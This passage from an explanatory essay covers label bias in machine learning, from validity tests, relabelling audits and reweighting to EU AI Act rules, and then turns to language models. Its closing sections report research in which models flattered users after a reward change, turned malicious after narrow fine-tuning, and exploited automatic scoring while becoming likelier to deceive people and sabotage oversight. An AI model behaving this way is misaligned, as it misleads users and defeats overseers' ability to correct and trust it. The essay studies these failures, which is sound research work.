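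This check would also have exposed the use of health costs to represent health needs. It can reveal a wrong target before anyone pays for training, but not how often the label and the goal differ in practice or whether the clerks recorded the decisions correctly.

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or job satisfaction, and they have developed tests for such measures. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this approach to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). These are some of the main tests, with examples for a firm that uses managers' ratings or sales figures as labels:

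| Test | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the same case gets the same label again | Two managers rate the same salesperson independently |
| Content validity | Whether the label covers the whole goal | Sales figures leave out whether customers come back |
| Convergent validity | Whether the label agrees with other measures of the same thing | Ratings rise with sales |
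| Discriminant validity | Whether the label follows things it shouldn't | Ratings are higher for people who share the manager's hobbies |
| Predictive validity | Whether the label forecasts results that should follow | People with high ratings keep their customers the next year |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people use the label | Staff push customers into contracts that they later cancel |

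Poor reliability limits how closely ratings can track true performance. If two managers' ratings correlate at 0.49, and their errors are independent, one manager's rating can correlate with true performance at no more than √0.49, or 0.7. High reliability doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because two managers may share a prejudice. Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same thing, has the same weakness. Ratings and promotions may agree closely because the same managers decided both.

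### Relabelling a sample

Developers can also have experts relabel some cases by a more expensive method and estimate how often the original labels were wrong. The estimate has to account for how they chose the cases. Suppose software marked 100 of 1,000 X-rays as pneumonia and 900 as clear. A panel of radiologists rereads all 100 positives and a random 100 of the negatives, and finds pneumonia in 80 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. Those 5 represent about 45 cases among all 900 negatives, so the software caught about 80 of 125 cases, or 64%. Counting only the X-rays the panel reread would give 80 of 85, or 94%.

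Rereading only the positives would have missed these 45 cases. The 64% figure is a rough estimate, because finding 5 cases in a sample of 100 is consistent with about 20 to 100 missed cases among the 900. The software's true detection rate could plausibly be between 44% and 80%. To compare men with women, the hospital would need a larger sample of negatives.

An audit can't find errors that the more expensive method also makes, such as missing a pneumonia that no reader can see on the X-ray. In hiring, a second panel could reread old applications with the names removed. This would show whether it agreed with the first panel, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

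Later outcomes can sometimes provide a more independent check. Suppose that, among patients whose X-rays the hospital labelled clear, 1% of men and 3% of women return within two weeks with pneumonia that a CT scan confirms. The labels probably miss more cases in women, though part of the difference might come from women returning more readily when they feel ill. The records also exclude patients who recovered at home or went elsewhere. Comparing outcomes among patients with equal scores revealed the problem with health costs, but a firm can compare outcomes only for the people it hired.

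### Testing elsewhere

Testing a model at another site can expose a shortcut that works only where the training data came from, as it did for the pneumonia models that recognised hospitals. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a newer example in *RoentMod*. They trained a model on real X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and about twice as many computer-generated ones. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.80 on held-out NIH images, 0.69 on PadChest from Spain, 0.57 on CheXpert from California and 0.55 on MIMIC-CXR from Boston.

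Some of the drop may come from the labels rather than the model. The labels recorded pneumonia in 0.9% of the NIH scans and 19.8% of those from Boston, which suggests that the two collections define it differently. The radiologists who audited CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also rejected more than half of the pneumonia labels they checked. Even a good model would score poorly against such labels. Conversely, a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as spotting a chest drain, won't cause a drop.

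Scoring each group of patients separately can reveal failures that the overall average hides, but the samples soon become small. If a model finds 16 of 20 pneumonias in one group, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. The scores also depend on how accurate each group's labels are.

### Changing one thing in an image

In a correspondence test, researchers swap the name on a résumé. To make a comparable change to an X-ray, Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, a program that adds a disease to an existing image. It combines RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a publicly available method for modifying images. A user supplies a scan and a short instruction such as "right pleural effusion", and the program tries to add that finding without changing the patient's anatomy.

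A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 altered images without knowing the instructions. They judged about 93% of the 800 images realistic. Six of the eight findings tested appeared in 89–99% of the images for which they were requested. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because these appeared only 76% and 70% of the time. The readers saw no unaltered scans for comparison, so the realism score may be too high.

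The researchers then took scans with no recorded findings, added one finding at a time, and tracked the predictions of four existing models. In all four, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. To compare the models, they converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores. In ElixrB, a Google model, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose especially sharply, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models partly use signs of one disease as a shortcut to others.

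Some of these increases may have been correct, because RoentMod often changed more than one thing in an image. When it was used to add fluid in the lungs, 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes such fluid. An enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images for every other finding. A model that reported an enlarged heart in the images that showed one would have been right. These extra changes don't explain every increase, such as a higher score for hernia after RoentMod added fluid.

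The researchers also used altered images for training. They combined real scans from 20,000 NIH patients with 136,000 synthetic ones and compared the result with an existing model trained only on real NIH scans. These are the AUCs:

| Finding | NIH, real scans only | NIH, with synthetic scans | PadChest, real scans only | PadChest, with synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
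| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The gains in Spain were mostly small, and other differences in how the two models were built could explain some of them. Ark+, which was trained on many more real scans, scored 0.88 for pneumonia on PadChest. The new model relied less on unrelated diseases, but it tended to overcorrect by underrating a second disease when one was already present, because each synthetic scan was generated to show only one finding.

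Editing images tests what a model responds to, but it can't show that the label was wrong for the goal. A model that perfectly predicted whether a radiologist would write "pneumonia" could pass the test and still miss every pneumonia that radiologists overlook.

### Documenting a dataset

Many of these checks depend on facts that only the people who made the dataset know. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators write a datasheet, which answers standard questions about why they created the dataset, how they collected and labelled it, and what uses it suits. A hospital can learn from a datasheet that software produced the labels, for example, but only if the creators know this and disclose it.

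Ceccon and colleagues propose adding numbers in a "data bias profile". It records the difference in size between two groups, the AUC with which the features reveal who belongs to which group, and a measure of possible label bias called the separation difference. For the last of these, developers train a model on the recorded labels and calculate

½ × [(AUC within A − AUC within D) + (AUC of A's positives over D's negatives − AUC of D's positives over A's negatives)]

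where A is the advantaged group and D the disadvantaged one. A high value means that the model has more trouble separating D's positives from negatives. When the researchers deliberately flipped labels, the measure rose on nearly all their datasets.

The hiring panel from the earlier example, which took 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, gives

½ × [(0.857 − 0.813) + (1.000 − 0.714)] = 0.17

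The result would be the same if the panel had been fair and the percentages reflected a real difference in a skill that the features do not record. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data that contain a real difference between groups.

The measure can also miss a bias that is applied consistently. Suppose a panel hires men who score above 50 on a test, but women only if they score above 70. A flexible model given each applicant's score and sex can separate hires from rejections perfectly, so all four AUCs equal 1 and the separation difference is zero. The profile also has no thresholds for how much bias is too much. Ceccon and colleagues describe it as a prototype that is useful for comparing datasets.

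### Changing the target, the labels or the sample

The most direct way to fix a wrong target is to choose a better one, assuming the new measure is closer to the goal for every group that matters. Developers can test how much the choice matters by training a model on each candidate target and comparing the results. If three targets produce shortlists of 50 people that share 45 names, the choice makes little difference, but if they share only ten, somebody has to decide which target fits the goal best. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using both expert judgment and measurement to choose among several targets.

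If the target is sound but the labels are wrong, experts can relabel the training cases, provided they can see what the original labellers missed. When the budget is small, relabelling the test set first usually makes sense, because developers can then measure whether other repairs work. If nobody can supply better labels, developers can limit the features to criteria that experts name, which can at least reduce how much bias the model learns.

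When certain cases are missing, developers can collect them, for example through deliberate exploration in hiring. This repair assumes that the new cases resemble the missing ones and have sound labels. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, removing all of the disadvantaged group from the training data significantly changed the gap between groups in only three of eight comparisons, and in one of those the gap shrank. They warn against using this result as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, well-labelled data from such groups for testing first and training second.

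They also argue that, when labels are biased, leaving a group out of training can serve that group better than including it. The evidence for this is weak. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one.

### Reweighting the examples

If developers can't get better data, they can change how much each example counts. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed giving each example the weight

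weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. During training, the computer multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, illustrate the method with ten firefighters who took a promotion exam:

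| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, promoted | 5 | 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.84 | 4.2 |
| White, not promoted | 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1.40 | 2.8 |
| Hispanic, promoted | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 1.80 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic, not promoted | 2 | 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.60 | 1.2 |

Before weighting, the promotion rate is 71% for the White firefighters and 33% for the Hispanic ones. After weighting, it is 60% for both. The method changes no labels, and the weights contain no information about who deserved promotion. It assumes that the two groups would have equal rates if the labels were right.

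Assuming that two groups have equal rates may be reasonable for promotions if there is independent evidence that the groups are equally able. It would be wrong for pneumonia in old and young patients, because older people get it more often. Weights based on that assumption would remove a real difference and make the model's estimates worse.

Equal overall hiring rates may also fail to make the selection fair. For the panel that hired 150 of 250 qualified men and 100 of 250 qualified women, and rejected 250 unqualified applicants of each sex, the weights bring the overall hiring rate for each sex to 25%. But a model that uses sex and qualification still predicts 0.54 for qualified men and 0.47 for qualified women, because the weights don't account for who was qualified. The 250 applicants it ranks highest would still all be men. Calculating the weights separately for qualified applicants would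 bring both predictions to 0.50, but the developers would need to know who was qualified.

Saini and colleagues also searched for the weights by trial and error. Their genetic algorithm starts with random sets of weights, trains a model with each, and repeatedly combines and alters the most successful sets. On eleven public datasets, they report better trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance than with calculated or equal weights, most often when fairness meant equal selection rates. Such trade-offs are hard to interpret if the recorded labels are biased, because a model that corrects the bias will disagree with those labels and so score lower on predictive performance.

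### Correcting for estimated label errors

A relabelling audit gives developers error rates that they can use to correct a model's predictions. Let a be the share of true negatives recorded as positive, and b the share of true positives recorded as negative. If the model predicts q, the corrected probability is

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the earlier example, the records missed 30% of one group's positives, so a person in that group with a true probability of 0.80 scored 0.56. With a = 0 and b = 0.3, the formula recovers the true probability, 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.80.

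The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If an audit finds that the records missed 30 of 100 true positives, the real miss rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 39%. The corrected score would then lie between 0.71 and 0.92.

The correction also assumes that the error rate is the same throughout the group. Suppose doctors miss half of the faint pneumonias and a tenth of the obvious ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average miss rate is still 30%. If a patient with faint signs and a patient with obvious signs both have a true probability of 0.80, the model predicts 0.40 for the first and 0.72 for the second. Dividing both by the average detection rate of 0.70 gives 0.57 and 1.03. A probability above 1 is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong, but most mistakes of this kind produce plausible numbers.

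In hiring, the error rates are usually guesses, because nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have done well. Ceccon and colleagues note that several methods correct biased labels under simplifying assumptions. These methods can work when their assumptions hold, but the records alone can't show whether they do.

### Constraining the output

Developers can leave the data unchanged and place a condition on the model's answers. During training, they can add a penalty for differences between groups, or train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's answers and adjust the first model until those predictions fail. After training, they can set a different threshold for each group. The result depends on which condition they choose.

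One common condition is demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. It doesn't use the labels, so biased labels can't distort the measurement, but it assumes that equal rates are right. In the example of the 500 qualified applicants, the two groups are defined as equally good, so taking 125 men and 125 women would be fair. A real firm would need evidence of that equality. The CDEI tutorial considers allowing different rates where applicants differ in experience, but warns that experience may itself reflect past discrimination.

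Another condition, equal opportunity, requires the model to find the same share of the positive cases in each group. In the earlier example of 100 women with a lung disease, the model found 90% of the recorded cases but only 63% of the women who were ill. If it also found 90% of the ill men, and the men's records were complete, it would meet the condition exactly when measured against the records, even though it missed a larger share of the ill women.

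### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these checks for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must manage their training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. This includes how they label the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Developers must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to comparing the label with the goal.

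Developers must look for biases that are likely to harm people's health or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. This happens, for example, when a firm retrains its hiring model on people hired on the model's recommendation. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and take suitable measures against the biases they find.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. An accurate record of a prejudiced decision contains no error in the ordinary sense, so for hiring data the duties to state assumptions and examine bias may matter more than the duty to avoid errors. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires, which matters when a hospital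 buys a model trained elsewhere. Article 10 does not specify a numerical threshold or a particular test. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves it unclear how developers should detect and reduce bias in practice.

To compare groups, developers need to know who belongs to each, which can require sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rule on using such data to a new Article 4a. Developers may exceptionally use it to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

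The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III of the AI Act covers hiring tools that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission's *Employment* page explains that these tools may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Medical devices fall under Annex I, as the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL notes in its summary of the old and new deadlines.

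The high-risk duties apply to a hiring tool lawfully put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For medical devices, the Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 10, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this applies to.

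## Does the same hold for large language models?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT on top of one. A general model normally hasn't been trained on a particular employer's hiring records, so it can't have copied that firm's past decisions. But it has still learned from recorded answers, which other people produced for other purposes.

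### What plays the part of the label

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on written answers, which is called fine-tuning, and then on scores for answers it writes itself, which is called reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own equivalent of a label:

| Stage | In place of the label | Goal | How the two can part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next word of an existing text | Knowledge and command of language | People write things that are false, outdated or prejudiced |
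| Fine-tuning | A model answer written by a person or another AI model | Good answers to users' requests | The writer can be wrong, or the answer can suit only its own context |
| Reinforcement learning | A rater's preference, or an automatic score | Answers that are correct and serve the user | An answer can please the rater or pass the automatic check without being right |

In pretraining, the features are the preceding words. The loss is normally cross-entropy, so the model's probability for each next word approximates how often that word follows them in the training texts. If 80% of the texts that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "she", the model learns a probability near 0.8. This describes the texts accurately, but the model may later be given a male nurse's résumé.

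Fine-tuning applies the same loss to chosen answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". When an existing model writes them, its mistakes become labels for the next model, much as a firm's hiring model can learn from its own earlier recommendations.

In reinforcement learning, the model has no recorded answer to copy. It writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI, these signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

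This changes what the model converges to. Suppose raters compare a frank answer with a flattering one and prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. A model fine-tuned on the preferred answers would flatter in about 55% of cases. A model that maximises the expected rating would flatter every time, just as a hiring cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a list of men. Developers usually soften this with a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best balance is

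new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

With rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, equal starting probabilities and β = 0.05, the model would still flatter 88% of the time.

General models that read scans are trained in similar stages, on text that includes captions or radiologists' reports. Errors in report labels and shortcuts such as relying on chest drains can therefore affect them too, and the effects can differ between patient groups.

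### Résumé audits that disagree

A manager can paste a résumé into a chatbot and ask for a score without defining a target variable or supplying any labelled examples. The prompt then has to convey what the firm means by a good applicant, and the model uses its training to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open.

Researchers have audited such screeners with correspondence tests. In 2024 a team at the University of Washington had three language models rank more than 500 real résumés for 500 job descriptions, according to *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* (Science News Explores). An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five leading models score about 361,000 invented résumés, an experiment they summarise in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5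 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b. The researchers assigned education, experience and skills at random, so any systematic difference between groups had to come from the names.

Three later audits asked chat models for a verdict on each applicant. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied how much information about the employer the prompt included. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 variants across the free versions of eight AI platforms, using three invented résumés under 18 names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the design Kline and colleagues had used on large employers. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview.

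| Audit | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) | Ranking | White names favoured 85% of the time, female names 11% |
| VoxDev | Score, 0–100 | All five models favoured women, and most marked down Black men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no | Almost no gap with short prompts; up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants with realistic ones |
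| Webster | Score, 1–100 | No consistent direction |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | GPT-3.5 favoured White and male names; the newer models favoured Black and female names or neither |

The sizes of the differences are hard to compare because the studies used different units. The 85% is how often the models preferred White names, and even a tiny preference could produce it if it were consistent. In the five-model experiment, GPT-3.5 scored women only about 0.45 points higher than men on the 100-point scale. But if employers interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, as about 35% of applicants did, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely than White men to get an interview, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Those differences are similar in size to many that Gao and colleagues found.

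GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. An audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences. If the four groups are equally large, Black applicants as a whole score only 0.07 points less than White applicants, because the higher scores for Black women offset the lower ones for Black men.

### Why the direction changes

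Gao and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the age of the model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, returned "yes" for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, almost exactly the gap in contact rates that Kline and colleagues measured among human recruiters. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The most recent OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

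They suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the patterns in the pretraining text and then came closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the audit contains only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after the later training. The model's age also can't explain why GPT-3.5 favoured women in the five-model experiment and men in this one. The two experiments differed in their résumés, prompts and the kind of answer they asked for, and they may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

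The University of Washington audit tested a different kind of screening. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) classes it as retrieval-based, which usually means comparing the embedding of a résumé with that of a job description. Such a system doesn't answer questions about whom to interview, so training a chatbot to answer them fairly might not affect it. This could explain why White and male names did so well in the audit.

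Karvonen and Marks provide the clearest evidence that the prompt matters, because they changed it while keeping the models and résumés the same. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, which worked with short prompts. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and a description of its company culture to the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

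Phrases praising diversity in Meta's description might have explained the direction of the gap, but it remained about as large after the researchers deleted them. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So an employer could test a screener, find no bias, and then make it biased by adding a paragraph about the company.

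For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal activity. They found the directions in that activity that distinguish race and gender, then shifted the activity along them to a neutral midpoint. This usually brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5. As with the redacted admissions files, a screener that passes such a test may still pick the wrong people.

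The wording of the job advertisement can also push scores the other way. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and found that assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference). Wording that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. But the main cause was a label that stated the candidate's group. Real applications seldom contain such a label, so the effects may be weaker when a model can infer the group only from a name.

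A small average gap can also occur alongside many individual differences. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, but it gave the two people different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. By their figures, about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Roy and colleagues tested four newer open models with Indian surnames and found no significant difference between protected caste or tribal groups and others. Yet for one weakened software résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and the gaps went in both directions, so these cases are better evidence of erratic scoring than of prejudice.

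### Can the model judge applicants at all?

A screener that gives everybody the same score has no gap between groups and no use. Webster therefore tested whether the platforms could match a résumé to a job. The table shows the scores that two of them gave three résumés for a human resources job:

| Résumé | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 83 | 92 |
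| Call-centre manager at a bank | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Across all the jobs, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores and none of the variation in Grok's. Grok also showed no difference between names on two of the three résumés, so it would have ranked among the fairest models in an audit that tested only for bias.

Webster then sent the platforms two service-industry résumés for a job as finance director. Neither applicant had finance experience, but one résumé was full of financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the ordinary résumé 15 and the absurd one 92. The slower version of LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. So Grok could give a low score, but it seems to have relied on vocabulary. ChatGPT gave both résumés low scores and described the absurd one as satirical or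 incoherent.

A model can judge résumés well without its scores varying much by name. ChatGPT's fast version was the best at matching résumés to jobs, and its average scores for the six combinations of race and gender never differed by more than about two points on the same résumé. The financial terms didn't mislead Gemini's fast version, but its scores depended heavily on the name. Compared with the same résumé without a name, it scored the weakest résumé 8 points lower for White women and 17 to 24 points lower for the other groups. It scored the human resources résumé 15 points lower for White men and 3 to 6 points lower for everyone else. Three résumés are too few to show how these systems treat applicants in general. Webster also tested only free consumer versions, and companies have since replaced many of those models.

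Newer models have similar weaknesses. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman (2026) found that many models couldn't consistently choose the better-qualified candidate when comparing résumés. Roy and colleagues wrote résumés for 14 jobs, then removed required qualifications or added desirable ones. After they removed three requirements from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72 to 59.5. But when asked for a yes or no, the model still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. Audits that record only yes-or-no decisions can miss effects of this size, whether they come from a change in qualifications or a change of name.

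Irrelevant details of presentation also affected the models' decisions. When Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés presented the same competence. The language models changed their decisions much more often than two simple word-matching programs, which did so in 4% and 5% of cases, although that doesn't make the programs better judges of applicants.

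Roy and colleagues advise employers to calibrate a screener on their own jobs in a small pilot. A pilot with altered résumés can test whether the scores respond to qualifications, but not whether high-scoring candidates do the job well. Human review may not catch the errors either. In a later experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little racial bias without recommendations, but they largely followed the bias when the recommendations were biased.

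### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. A change to the training scores had unintentionally made the new version flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

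The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when it appeared, but the goal was an answer that served the user well. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

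An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can cause training to reward flattery over frankness. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the frank answer gets 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.2w. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds 0.25, although the main signal still ranks the two correctly.

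OpenAI's tests before the release had given good results. In one, a small number of users tried the model, and the company judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their preferences. This test shared a bias with the training, just as a held-out set of a hiring panel's decisions shares the bias of the decisions used for training. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

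Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, but it gave no figures for how much.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can teach a model something unintended even when it learns exactly the answers it is given. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

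*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the controls that the researchers ran. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Learning to write flawed code therefore wasn't enough to cause the wider change. The model apparently learned something about the intention as well as the code, since giving flawed code to someone who wants to study it is helpful, but slipping it into someone's program is sabotage.

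The rule that a model approximates the average label applies only to inputs like those in the training data. The 6,000 examples specified what the model should write when someone asked for a program, but they included no questions about money or politics, so the model's answers to such questions did not affect the training loss. Many settings of the parameters fit the coding answers about equally well, and training happened to find one that also changed the model's answers to other questions.

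Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice didn't. After training on incorrect advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

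The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the network that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced them. They infer that narrow bad examples activate a type of character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, also became misaligned through reinforcement learning when an automatic grader rewarded it for wrong answers, although the grader gave it only scores and no examples to copy.

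How often this happens depends on the data and the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions on subjects outside the training data. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous advice about sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used the same three kinds of advice on two smaller models, but half of the training data was ordinary conversations. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

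Ordinary label errors are less likely to have such a dramatic effect, because the bad advice in these experiments was wrong throughout and mostly written by a model on request. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share that was incorrect. With data that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Just 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

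Wang and colleagues also trained a model on real programming tasks, and it learned to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring. The model became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage attempts to oversee it, though it didn't become broadly misaligned.
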